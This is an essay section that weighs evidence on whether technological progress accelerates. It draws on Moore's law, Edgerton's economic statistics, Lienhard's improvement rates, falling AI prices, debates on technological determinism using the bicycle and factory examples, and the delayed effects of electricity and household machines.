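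Engineers have compared enough technologies to check this. Jessika Trancik, Doyne Farmer and colleagues examined the prices and performance of 62 technologies. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, they found that doubling like that in Moore's law predicts progress fairly well, with some caveats. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) also reports exponential improvement in 28 technologies, but at widely different rates. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) sorts nearly all US patents into fields and estimates each field's rate of improvement from how central its patents are. The estimates run from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for network management software. Performance takes about 37 years to double at the lowest rate and less than a year at the highest.

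Exponential growth is therefore not unique to computing. An article in Communications of the ACM suggests that it is, but that would be true only if "exponential" just meant "fast". A forecaster who applies the chip industry's growth curve to medicine may be roughly right that growth is exponential but badly wrong about its rate.

### Edgerton's statistics

In *Ever accelerating hype*, Edgerton (1997) looked for acceleration in the economic record and found a slowdown instead. The world economy grew considerably more slowly from 1973 to 1992 than from 1950 to 1973. In the United States, Japan, the European Union and Britain, growth had slowed in each decade since the 1960s.

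Edgerton acknowledged that total output could hide faster change in what an economy produces. But what people did for a living also changed dramatically during the fast-growing postwar decades. Between 1954 and 1966, Italy lost 2.8 million agricultural jobs, Germany 1.4 million and France 1.3 million. The six founding members of the Common Market relied on coal for 75 percent of their energy in 1950 and 31 percent in 1967. Edgerton did not know whether economies had restructured faster since then, but saw no obvious sign of it.

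He next compared research effort with research output. One analyst estimated that the world spent about as much on research and development in 1990 alone as in the thirty years from 1945 to 1975. US patenting had nonetheless stayed at about its 1970s level. An OECD measure of inventiveness rose only from 5.1 patents per 10,000 people in 1984 to 5.5 in 1994, and the EU's figure rose from 2.2 to 2.5.

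Edgerton warned that we can learn little from such numbers about important changes in the quality of technology. Later work on patents supports his warning. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) plots US patents from 1835 to 2010 and finds that the total clearly accelerated, but cites research finding that truly new technological capabilities appear more and more slowly while inventors keep combining existing ones. Funk and Owen-Smith, in a 2017 study listed in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), examined 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005. They measured how far each patent displaced the earlier inventions it built on, and found that the average patent had become less disruptive.

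Edgerton also argues that people credit technology with changes that have other causes. His example is the collapse of the British coal industry, which he attributes largely to a new emphasis on markets. He adds that people confuse the date of an invention with the date of its effects. Electricity raised American productivity most between the world wars, decades after Edison's work in the 1880s.

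However, if electricity took forty years to raise productivity, slow growth in 1997 could not rule out a similarly delayed gain from computing. American productivity growth did pick up for several years from the mid-1990s, before slowing again after 2004. Edgerton did not deny that change might be faster than ever, and wrote only that "the case has not been proven". Nor did he welcome slow change, and he mentioned the Northern line of the London Underground as something that badly needed new technology.

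Others have drawn a bolder conclusion from similar evidence. According to Scientific American, the economist Robert Gordon calls the hundred years before 1970 "the special century" because all the key technologies of modern life were in place by its end. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, a 2019 article from the American think tank ITIF, makes the case with adoption figures. The share of US households with a radio rose from 10 percent in 1925 to 68 percent ten years later, and the number of registered motor vehicles rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926.

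The car figures amount to a doubling every two and a quarter years, close to the pace of Moore's law. Technology could spread very fast in the early twentieth century, but almost anything grows fast in percentage terms when it starts from almost nothing. So in 1926, as now, fast early growth in a new technology is weak evidence about technology in general.

### Three replies

Not all of Nordmann's opponents disputed his description of ordinary life. *What Singularity?*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, concedes that a middle-class family of the 1950s lived about as comfortably as one does today. The writer argues that opposition has slowed technologies that people see and use, such as nuclear power, because campaigners can easily attack them, while computing met no resistance and advanced tremendously. Basic science also kept advancing, leaving a store of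 unused knowledge, and the writer thinks "huge apparent advances could happen almost overnight" if attitudes changed or a more enthusiastic country took the lead.

Opposition may explain why nuclear power progressed slowly, but it doesn't explain slow progress in technologies that hardly anyone opposed. Steam turbines also improved slowly, though nobody campaigned against making them more efficient. The post's examples of scientific progress are also weak. It lists a workable quantum electrodynamics among the achievements of Nordmann's lifetime, but physicists had one by the late 1940s, during his grandmother's lifetime and before he was born. It also lists a map of the human brain, though nobody had produced a complete one. If opposition can hold technology back for half a century, forecasting how fast technology will advance also requires forecasting politics.

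Readers who commented on Nordmann's essay in 2009 made the simpler charge that he had chosen his inventions selectively. One of them, TomC, wrote that he had agreed with Nordmann at first but changed his mind while listing inventions that had appeared since about 1957. His list includes magnetic resonance imaging, satellite navigation, pacemakers, container shipping, cash machines and email. Another reader pointed out that the essay's illustrated timeline proved nothing, because it depended on which inventions were included.

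They were right, and critics make the same objection to Kurzweil's milestones, but it does not help the case for acceleration. TomC's list is long partly because he counts eight-track cassettes, videotape, DVDs and Blu-ray discs separately, while Nordmann's has a single entry for plastics. Without a rule for how large a change must be to count as one item, either man could make his list the longer one by adding smaller items.

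The third reply is that most technologies don't need to accelerate as long as computing does, because computing drives the rest. A commenter called Steve Blom argued that growing computer power had made possible most inventions since 1950. Kelly noticed the same division, writing on his blog The Technium that technologies based on information follow Kurzweil's curves, while those based on energy, such as transportation and batteries, generally do not.

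If computing drives the rest of technology, its growth should show up in other fields. Figures from Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, suggest that little of it has. In *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law*, Smil (2022) compares Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors in 1971, with a chip from half a century later that had more than 50 billion, an increase of about 40 percent a year. In an earlier IEEE Spectrum column, *Moore's Curse*, he calculated that American corn yields have risen 2 percent a year since 1950, that steam turbogenerators became 1.5 percent more efficient a year during the twentieth century, and that the energy needed to make steel fell by 1.7 percent a year from 1950 to 2010. Over fifty years, growth of 2 percent a year multiplies a quantity by 2.7, while growth of 40 percent a year multiplies it by about 20 million.

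Faster computers speed up only computation, so a project that spends a tenth of its time on calculation can finish at most a tenth sooner, however fast the machines become. Defenders reply that AI may take over the other nine-tenths. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which introduces a paper written with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, places the period of rapid progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. That version of the singularity, like Good's intelligence explosion, doesn't depend on past acceleration, so neither Nordmann nor Edgerton refutes it.

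### Lienhard's case for acceleration

The mechanical engineer John Lienhard argued that technological change accelerated, without relying on lists of inventions or economic output. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (1979), published in the journal of the Society for the History of Technology, he calculated how much each of fourteen technologies improved in thirty years, which he took as an inventor's working life. The table gives some of his results.

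| Technology | Measure | Period | Improvement in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 2-fold |
| Steam power | Thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold |
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 1.9-fold |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 10-fold |
| Liquid-fueled rockets | Height reached | 1926–1957 | 807-fold |
| Computers | Speed of addition | 1945–1970 | 10¹²-fold |

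Until the 1830s, the technologies Lienhard studied roughly doubled in quality over a working life. After that, each new technology tended to improve faster than those before it. Lienhard concluded that advances in technology had begun to speed up further advances, and he connected this with the rise of organized research. He also found that an established technology keeps improving at the rate it started with. Land vehicles, for example, kept gaining speed at the same pace after airplanes overtook them.

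His rules make a slowdown hard to find. He leaves out a technology once it is "complete" (invention can no longer improve it much) or once people lose the motivation to improve it. The efficiency of steam power flattened after about 1850, and he ended the series there. Each exclusion is reasonable alone, but together they remove most of the plateaus. Selection may also have inflated the recent rates. Any history of technology would include clocks and steam engines, but a technology only a few decades old is likely to attract a forecaster's attention because it is improving fast. Five of the most recent examples came from other people's papers on technological growth.

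Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. Lienhard measured cold by one divided by the absolute temperature, which grows without limit near absolute zero. On that scale, the 62-degree drop between 1877 and 1898 counts as a fivefold improvement, and the 3.5-degree drop between 1908 and 1932 as a sixfold one. He had a good physical reason for this choice, but someone who measured in degrees would see progress slowing to a stop.

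Lienhard calculated that, if the trend continued, devices invented in 1979 would improve 5 million-fold every decade. By the same formula, a technology that started in 2019 should improve about a hundredfold every year. METR's time horizon for AI systems, whose data begin in 2019, has grown at most 17-fold a year. That is far faster than clocks or steam engines improved, but much slower than the trend Lienhard thought he had measured would predict.

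### Measures that disagree

Looking at the same periods through different measures gives no common answer.

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a leading chip | – | Up 40 percent a year, 1971–2021 |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | Up 5.6 percent a year, 1900–1958 | Almost unchanged since 1958 |
| US life expectancy at birth | Up 21 years, 1900–1950 | Up 9 years, 1950–2000 |
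| US output per hour worked | Up about 2.8 percent a year, 1947–1973 | Up about 1.5 percent a year, 2007–2019 |

The travel figures are Smil's, and those for life expectancy and output per hour come from official American statistics. Even a single row can depend on small decisions. In *Moore's Curse*, Smil starts with ocean liners at 35 kilometers an hour and finds a 25-fold increase by 1958. In his 2022 column, he starts with express trains at 100 kilometers an hour and finds less than a tenfold increase over the whole century. For chips, the result depends on the measure used. The number of components kept doubling after 2000, but clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its operations, leveled off around then because faster chips produced too much heat.

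Measuring how fast technology as a whole has changed requires combining such measures, and the answer can depend on how they are combined. In a world with two technologies that both start at 1, where one doubles every two years and the other improves by 2 percent a year, neither accelerates in relative terms.

| How the two are combined | Total after 20 years | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 20 |
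|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 513 | 22 percent | 41 percent |
| Geometric average | 39 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| The slower one sets the pace | 1.5 | 2 percent | 2 percent |

The ordinary average accelerates because the faster-growing technology makes up more and more of it. The geometric average, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, grows steadily. The last row suits cases where people need both technologies together. For example, a faster navigation computer doesn't get an airliner across the Atlantic much sooner. Each method is sensible for some purpose, but none is the natural measure of "technology".

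Economists deal with this problem by weighting goods according to what people spend on them, roughly as productivity statistics do. A defender of acceleration can object that these statistics miss improvements in quality, especially in computing. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf found in 2016 that such errors did not explain the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004.

### The price of AI

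Quality is especially hard to measure for AI, where a better model often launches at the same price as the one it replaces. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compares ways of tracking what developers charge per token, the unit of text they bill by. Tracking each model's own price, as statistical agencies do for software, shows a fall of 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu also estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and found that the price of a given level of capability fell by 40 percent a year.

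Buyers care more about the price of a completed task than the price per token, and newer "reasoning" models use many more tokens per task. In the first version of the paper, Zhu reported that the price per token was falling steeply while the price per completed task had stopped falling. He withdrew the result about tasks in the revised version, where three ways of estimating the trend give conflicting directions.

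| Method | Period | Yearly change in price per task | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025–July 2026 | +36 percent | −46 to +326 percent |
| 7-month windows | September 2025–July 2026 | +120 percent | −15 to +475 percent |
| 13-month windows | March–July 2026 | −38 percent | −77 to +86 percent |

(Zhu gives the changes as logarithms, converted here to percentages.) Every interval includes zero, so the data can't show whether finishing a task became cheaper or more expensive. The main reason is that Zhu had measurements of each model's token use only from July or August 2026 and had to apply them to all the earlier months.

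Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, whom Zhu cites, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, or by 92 percent a year. Zhu's task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models in their comparison, too few to test that estimate. Depending on the question, the price of AI has fallen by 7, 40 or 92 percent a year, or may not have fallen at all. Prices also reflect competition and subsidies, so none of these figures measures technical progress alone.

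Zhu also tested how much the token result depended on the choice of benchmarks. He removed six that his checks had flagged as possibly contaminated, meaning some models may have seen the questions during training. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. But when he treated the capability estimates as exact, removing the six benchmarks reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 59 percent to 32 percent. His preferred method, which allows for errors in the capability estimates, gave a smaller reduction that could be due to chance. The choice of benchmarks therefore had little effect on the ranking but more on the estimated gaps between models, and a claim that progress is accelerating depends on the size of those gaps.

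## Does technology develop along a single path?

A forecaster who draws one curve through many technologies must assume that they are all moving in the same direction. To extend the curve, the forecaster must also assume that they will keep following it. Critics often call this technological determinism, but the term covers several claims, and a singularity forecast does not depend on all of them.

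### Two theses about technology

The philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg, in *The Limits of Technical Rationality*, a chapter of his book *Questioning Technology* (1999), divides determinism into two theses. "Unilinear progress" holds that technology advances through a fixed sequence of stages, each making the next possible. A society can move through the sequence quickly or slowly but can't choose a different one. "Determination by the base" holds that institutions must adapt to the technology a society uses. For example, railroads run to a timetable, so people who had told time by church bells and the sun came to need watches.

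Feenberg rejects both theses but keeps one part of unilinear progress, the claim that technology rises from lower to higher levels. He rejects the other part, that technology must pass through a single sequence of stages, and argues that it could reach higher levels by several routes.

| Claim | Feenberg's view | Role in a singularity forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Technology rises from lower to higher levels | Plausible, and compatible with many routes | Essential, in the stronger form that some quantity rises at a predictable rate |
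| It passes through a single sequence of stages | False | Essential only if the forecaster counts stages |
| Society must adapt to it | False | Essential in some form, because the forecaster predicts a break in human affairs |

Adams's phases and Kurzweil's milestones rely on a single sequence of development. If people could have reached the computer by another route, with different milestones at different intervals, the spacing on Kurzweil's chart describes only the route they happened to take. A forecaster who extends computations per dollar avoids this problem, because that forecast requires only that the number keep rising at the same rate, whatever route technology takes.

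A forecast of a break is harder to defend without the claim that society must adapt. If societies could adopt powerful computers selectively, or reshape them to suit existing institutions, the same curve could lead to very different ways of life. The forecast could still hold if people have choices, as long as every choice they are likely to make leads to a break.

### The case for a fixed sequence

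The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", the claim that Feenberg rejects most firmly. He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist, and he thought the mills had to come in that order. In his view, the hydroelectric plant and then nuclear power came next, and no society could reach one stage without passing through those before it.

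Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question, so he offered evidence he called only suggestive. Inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier of knowledge. Kelly later used the same phenomenon in a broader argument that inventions are inevitable. Simultaneous invention shows that a step was within reach but can't show that it was the only one, and inventors who face the same market may simply be responding to the same demand.

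Heilbroner also cited a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who found 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. Heilbroner thought inventions would not cluster like this if they came at random. That seems right, but the count supports Feenberg's view at least as well. Once people want to fly and know enough to try, someone will probably manage it, but with 21 ways to do it, it is much harder to predict which kind of machine they will build.

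Heilbroner also pointed to the absence of leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, and most advances look incremental in retrospect. But small steps are compatible with branching, since people can move gradually down any of several paths. The evidence is also a problem for singularity forecasts, because it suggests that technology doesn't make sudden breaks. A forecaster could reply that small steps taken fast enough would feel like a break to the people living through them.

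Finally, he argued that technology is predictable in outline. He thought many scientists would be willing to make general predictions 25 or even 50 years ahead. But he denied that anyone could give a timetable of future discoveries, which is what forecasters do when they put a date on the singularity.

Heilbroner's two deeper reasons are stronger than this evidence. To build a machine, people need to know how it can be built, and they need the skill and equipment to make it. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but an economical steam engine wasn't possible until large iron cylinders could be cast accurately, and even then James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. A new machine also requires many industries to change their products together, which takes specialized firms and a large stock of capital, and both build up slowly.

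These constraints explain why some inventions could not have come earlier, but they don't determine which of the possible inventions people will make next. Even in Heilbroner's sequence, the link between steam and hydroelectric power is weak. Water turbines descend from waterwheels, and electric generators came out of research on magnetism. The steam engine helped hydroelectric power mainly by creating demand for skilled metalworking, which a society rich in rivers might have developed in some other way.

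Heilbroner set several limits on his thesis. He warned that arguments about technical sequences can easily treat an earlier step as necessary just because it came first. His sequence applies only to societies that want to develop a technology of production, and what those societies reward affects where they apply that technology. He recommended "soft determinism" about the social effects of machines. Machines shape how work is organized, but their designers have to consider the wages and education of the available workers. He was confident that the computer would produce a society with technicians and bureaucrats, but could not say whether that society would also have capitalists or commissars.

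Heilbroner treated determinism as a problem of one historical period. Market economies had released technical change before there were institutions strong enough to guide it, so technology seemed to be an outside force. He expected change to continue at least as fast as before, and he thought the problem would last until the public gained far more control over technology. His argument can therefore support a rough order of events in a singularity forecast, but not dates, and it applies only while public control of technology remains weak.

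### The bicycle

Sociologists have tested the idea of a single sequence on particular machines. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker study the bicycle by starting with the groups who cared about it and asking what each group thought was wrong with the machines on offer. The usual history of the bicycle runs in a line from the "boneshaker" of the 1860s through the high-wheeled penny-farthing to the low-wheeled "safety" that people still ride, with other machines as failed side branches.

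The high-wheeler's main riders were young men "of means and nerve" who wanted a bicycle for sport. Convention kept women on tricycles. In 1885, a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Pinch and Bijker count the opponents of cycling as a relevant group, since they threw stones and thrust sticks into the wheels. The machine's height was part of the sport for a young racer but a serious defect for someone who wanted to get across town. Feenberg describes the racing bicycle and the bicycle used for transportation as different technologies that shared many elements.

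High-wheel bicycles had a large front wheel so that they would travel farther with each turn of the pedals. The pedals were fixed to the wheel's hub, so one turn moved the bicycle forward by the wheel's circumference, which was 4.3 meters for a 54-inch wheel. The length of the rider's legs limited how large the wheel could be. A chain removes that limit. If it turns a 28-inch rear wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, the bicycle travels as far as a high-wheeler with a 56-inch wheel, and a higher gear ratio can take it farther than any wheel a person could straddle.

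Harry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a chain drive to the rear wheel and looks like the obvious ancestor of the modern bicycle. It failed commercially, while safer versions of the high-wheeler, such as the Facile, found buyers. A cyclist in 1880 had little reason to expect later bicycles to follow the Bicyclette rather than the Facile. Feenberg adds that high-wheelers and safety bicycles shared the market for years and that neither developed from the other. Historians drew a line of progress only after the safety bicycle had won the market and they looked back for its ancestors.

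The way the safety bicycle won is less helpful to critics of determinism. In 1888, John Boyd Dunlop patented an air-filled tire to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not consider vibration a problem and laughed at the tire until riders who used it began to beat them. A low bicycle could now be faster as well as safer, so people who had disagreed about what a bicycle was for could want the same machine. Good chains and tires also depended on manufacturing skill, as Heilbroner would have predicted. Perhaps any society that could make both and wanted pedal-powered travel would have ended up with something like the safety bicycle.

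The history of the recumbent bicycle, which the cyclist rides lying back, suggests that speed alone did not determine which bicycle design became standard. In 1933, Francis Faure rode a recumbent 45 kilometers in an hour, farther than anyone had ridden an upright bicycle in that time. The next year the Union Cycliste Internationale, which governs the sport, excluded recumbents from its competitions. Riders of recumbents inside streamlined shells have since covered more than 90 kilometers in an hour, while the upright record, set in 2022, is 56.8 kilometers. Much of the difference comes from the shell, which the rules also exclude. A curve of bicycle speeds would therefore depend on which bicycles the forecaster included.

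A small governing body influenced this outcome more than most riders did. In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Klein and Kleinman (2002) draw on organizational sociology and political economy to add such inequalities of influence to Pinch and Bijker's approach. They matter here because most people may find a technology's path very hard to change even if it could have gone differently.

### "Technology" as an agent

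A historian of the bicycle can name the makers, riders and officials who shaped it. Someone who generalizes across bicycles, looms, vaccines and computer chips has no single group of people to name, and so writes that "technology" advances, makes demands or cannot be stopped. Philosophers call this reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing that acts.

Fisher and Severini trace how Kurzweil's work moves from summarizing past inventions to claiming that history has a purpose. He extends the law of accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe, treating it as a growth of order, and describes that growth as the "purpose" of technological change.

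Fisher and Severini argue that Suleyman avoids claiming that the universe has a purpose only by turning technology itself into a "Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate". In *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg notes that people in business and government also commonly treat technical progress as a force from outside society. He compares determinism to histories that make the ending seem inevitable from the start, because determinism treats the logic of the finished object as the cause of its development.

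A forecast isn't wrong just because it uses a figure of speech. Economists can say that prices rise without treating prices as agents, because they can restate the claim in terms of buyers and sellers. Similarly, Kurzweil says that engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and Suleyman writes about costs and incentives. But a forecast about what people will do depends on the conditions under which they act. Engineers need funding, customers may lose interest, and governments may intervene. The trend may still be likely to continue, but calling it inevitable requires an argument.

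Fisher and Severini argue that a forecaster of an AI transformation has to show three things: that a non-biological intelligence is feasible and people could recognize it, that the process of historical change stays much the same over the long run, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable must be certain of all three. They also criticize Modis for treating the S-curve as a natural pattern of growth and so grouping many unrelated processes together. Replacing an exponential with an S-curve changes the forecast but keeps the assumption that history follows a standard pattern.

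### Steady trends with many designs

A defender of extrapolation can accept everything that Pinch and Bijker say about the bicycle, because contingent designs can still share something that follows a steady trend. In *Subversive Rationalization*, Feenberg (1992) describes such a trend in computers, whose speed, power and memory kept improving while corporate planners struggled with the question of what computers were for.

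Andrew Feenberg's example is the Minitel, a terminal that the French telephone company gave its subscribers so that they could consult databases. Many used it mainly to chat anonymously with strangers, often in search of sex or companionship. A forecaster could have been right about how quickly such terminals would improve and still have missed what people would do with them. The example doesn't count against Kurzweil's curves of computing power, but his conclusions about human life need more support than those curves provide.

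A forecaster would have to show, among other things, that the measure still tracks progress when designs change. In 1880, someone could reasonably have measured the progress of the bicycle by the diameter of its front wheel, which determined how far it went with each turn of the pedals. Wheels had been getting larger for a decade. Then the chain drive made speed independent of wheel size, and the best bicycles had small wheels again. Speed was the better measure, but a forecaster would have had to understand a design that had not yet succeeded to know that in advance.

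The rate would also have to stay the same when what people want and what they are willing to pay for change. A trend line that stays straight through several changes of design is some evidence that it would. The evidence is weaker if the same industry kept spending more to maintain the rate, because the trend may then depend on a commitment that could end. Comparing periods or countries with very different levels of support would be more informative.

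Finally, a given level of performance would need to have similar consequences under different institutions. Feenberg tests this idea with the British debate over child labor and the length of the working day. In 1844 a member of Parliament objected that the proposed limits were in principle an argument for abolishing factory labor. Parliament restricted the work anyway, and factories survived. Employers intensified the labor of the remaining workers, while children became learners and entered the workforce later, with more skill and discipline. Engineers then designed machines for workers with those skills.

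The episode shows that factory owners were wrong about what their machines required. The laws may not explain the whole decline in child labour, since rising wages and new machinery may also have reduced demand for it. Britain kept its factories but changed the terms on which people worked there, and the new system of schooling helped supply the workers that factories wanted. A forecaster could accept that societies will have this kind of choice about AI and still expect AI to transform them.

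### Competition and the cost of refusing

Competition may explain why societies often choose how they adopt a technology but seldom manage to avoid it. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that military and economic competition can push societies toward particular technologies. Societies try different machines and forms of organization. The societies that gain wealth or military power as a result tend to expand, or their rivals copy them. Societies that refuse a technology may lose territory or markets, or adopt it later under pressure. The overall pattern looks like technology developing by its own logic, although it results from human choices at every step.

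Dafoe uses this mechanism to reconcile determinists with their critics, since the two groups often study change at different scales. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and one accepts a technology that raises its growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. After ten years it is only about 10 percent ahead, so the other country can refuse the technology without losing much. After a century, the first country's output is 2.7 times the other's. A historian who studies the first decade will find that the countries had plenty of choice, while one who compares them a century later may find that refusing led to a large loss of output.

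Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns fits this pattern. The government restricted the making of guns and let its firearms fall behind those of Europe for some two centuries, which it could do only because it faced little threat from stronger rivals abroad. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers bought and built modern weapons as fast as they could.

Dafoe's proposal gives Vinge's remark about automation a general basis, and it is a better reply to Feenberg than an appeal to the nature of technology would be. A country might reshape the factory or the computer to suit its values, but competition with rivals limits how much wealth or power it can give up to do so. The bicycle, an example Feenberg himself calls "reassuringly innocent", is a poor test of this argument because hardly any country's survival depended on bicycle design.

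Still, competition doesn't determine the path of technology precisely enough to support a dated forecast. Even when the stakes are high, it can take a long time to spread a new method. The French gunsmith Honoré Blanc made muskets with interchangeable parts in the 1780s, shortly before France went to war with most of Europe. Yet, as Heilbroner notes, the system failed in France and Britain for lack of government interest or a market, and succeeded in the United States with government support and high labor costs. Rivals can also agree to hold back, though such agreements can be hard to enforce. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program. Belief in a coming singularity can itself intensify competition, regardless of how much advantage the technology offers.

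Even when rivals compete as hard as they can, they may stop trying to increase the quantity that a forecaster has charted. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons, and the largest Soviet test, in 1961, reached about 50 megatons. The maximum yield had doubled on average every 17 months, faster than the number of components on a chip. Another decade at that pace would have produced a bomb of about 7,000 megatons, but no country has tested a bomb larger than the Soviet one. The arms race continued, but both superpowers put their effort into missiles that could carry several smaller warheads and deliver them more accurately.

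## What does the single curve leave out?

Bomb yields stopped rising because governments began to want other things from their weapons. A measure of technical performance can also keep rising for decades and change little outside the laboratory. The curve shows what the best machines can do, but a forecast about human affairs also has to account for who uses them, how long people take to reorganize their work around them, and what else has to improve first.

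### Horses and rockets

Lists of milestones date a technology by its invention. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), Edgerton asks which technologies people were using at a given time, and finds many that no such list would mention. A review in the London Review of Books calls the horse perhaps his most surprising example. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with far more horses than Napoleon had taken to Russia, and its army still had 1.2 million in 1945.

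The same army had the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. It was a great step in the rapid improvement of liquid-fueled rockets that Lienhard measured, but it was a waste as a weapon. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who reviewed the book for Strange Horizons, writes that Germany could have built 24,000 fighter planes for the same money. He adds that each V-2 killed one civilian on average, while two slave laborers died making it. The B-52 bomber is the opposite case. The United States built its last one in 1962, yet B-52s dropped 31 percent of all American bombs in the Gulf War of 1991.

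A machine's performance can be a poor guide to its importance, but so can its use at any one moment. Later rockets descended from the V-2 carried satellites and nuclear warheads. The London review, written in 2007, describes Apple's new iPhone as a touch-screen phone with otherwise familiar functions, and says that short range had so far kept electric cars from succeeding commercially. By 2024, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids. Counting what people use corrects an exaggerated picture of the past, but it doesn't help predict which new machines will stay marginal.

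The reviewer also suggests that computing power can prolong the life of older technologies. For example, computer analysis of how train wheels meet the rail has lowered railroads' fuel and operating costs. Here Moore's law helps a nineteenth-century form of transport stay competitive, which is progress but not much of a break with the past.

### Forty years of waiting for electricity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric power to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent.

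Buying electric motors was easier than reorganizing factories around them. According to a column on the History News Network, a steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, so builders stacked the floors around it, and drive belts carried power to the machines at a single speed. Factory owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, each of which drove a group of machines. The larger gains came later, when every machine had its own motor. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places the whole change from steam engines and shafts to individual motors between 1880 and 1930.

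Once each machine had a motor, a factory no longer needed heavy overhead shafts. Builders could put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. Managers could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. But David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that replacing a serviceable steam-era factory was usually unprofitable, so many owners kept theirs. In American manufacturing, output relative to the capital and labor employed grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

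A forecaster in 1885 using a curve of generator performance could have been right about electric power but expected its effects a generation too early. Someone who extrapolated the productivity figures in 1919 would have missed the surge that followed, because productivity had grown slowly for three decades.

The IMF (2025) adds a simpler reason for such delays. The first industries to use steam power made up a small fraction of the economy, so even rapid improvement in them barely raised overall productivity. If an industry that produces 3 percent of a country's output becomes 10 percent more productive in a year, the country's productivity rises by 0.3 percent.

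### More blood tests than doctors can use

Some technologies depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. Nordmann gives the example of the "lab on a chip", a device that runs biochemical tests on tiny samples. By 2008 such devices had greatly increased the number of measurements a laboratory could get from one drop of blood, and enthusiasts expected a second Moore's law to transform diagnosis. Nordmann objected that doctors already had more physiological information than they could put to good use. To predict disease from those measurements, they would need great advances in pathology, physiology and systems biology, which studies how the parts of an organism interact.

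More measurements can make diagnosis harder. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a test so that 95 percent of healthy people fall inside it. A healthy person who takes 20 independent tests therefore has a 64 percent chance of at least one abnormal result, and with 100 tests the chance is over 99 percent. Somebody then has to know which abnormal results matter. In South Korea, widespread ultrasound screening raised the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while the death rate hardly changed.

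In other cases the knowledge exists before the instrument needed to apply it. In 1997, researchers found that a pregnant woman's blood contains DNA from the fetus. Once DNA sequencing was cheap enough, companies turned the discovery into a blood test for Down syndrome, which went on sale in 2011 and spread quickly. The falling price of sequencing was essential, but nobody could have predicted the test from a price curve without knowing the biology.

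### Who does the washing

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian of technology Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked whose work each new household machine had saved. An iron stove burned less fuel than an open hearth, so men and boys had less wood to chop. It also let a woman cook several dishes at once, and families came to expect several dishes. The washing machine made each load much easier, but families that had sent their laundry out or hired a laundress began doing it at home, and they changed their clothes and sheets more often. Surveys found that full-time American housewives worked a little over 50 hours a week in the 1920s and about as long in the 1960s.

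Cowan concluded that the machines let a woman working alone keep her family as clean and healthy as a middle-class housewife of 1850 could with several helpers. The economist Valerie Ramey later estimated that prime-age American women as a whole spent about six hours a week less on housework in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005, partly because more of them took jobs. Men's hours rose by 13 over the whole period. The speed or price of washing machines would have been a poor guide to any of these changes, which depended on wages, standards of cleanliness and ideas about who should do the laundry.

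Edgerton gives a more recent example of work being shifted to other people. According to the London Review of Books' account of it, IKEA had sold 28 million Billy bookcases since 1978, all made by conventional mass production, and left the last stage of transport and the assembly to unpaid customers. Productivity statistics divide output by the hours worked in businesses, so a company can raise its measured productivity by handing a task to its customers, without any new technology.

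### Coal and wages

A curve of technical progress also leaves out nontechnical causes. Edgerton had a good case for blaming markets for the collapse of British coal mining. The government defeated the miners' strike of 1984–85, closed pits and then privatized the electricity industry, whose new owners no longer had to favor British coal. But many of them chose gas partly because of the combined-cycle turbine, which gets much more electricity from the same fuel by using waste heat to drive a second turbine. Gas supplied almost none of Britain's electricity in 1990 and more than a third in 2000. Market reform explains the timing of the switch, but gas would have been less attractive without the turbine.

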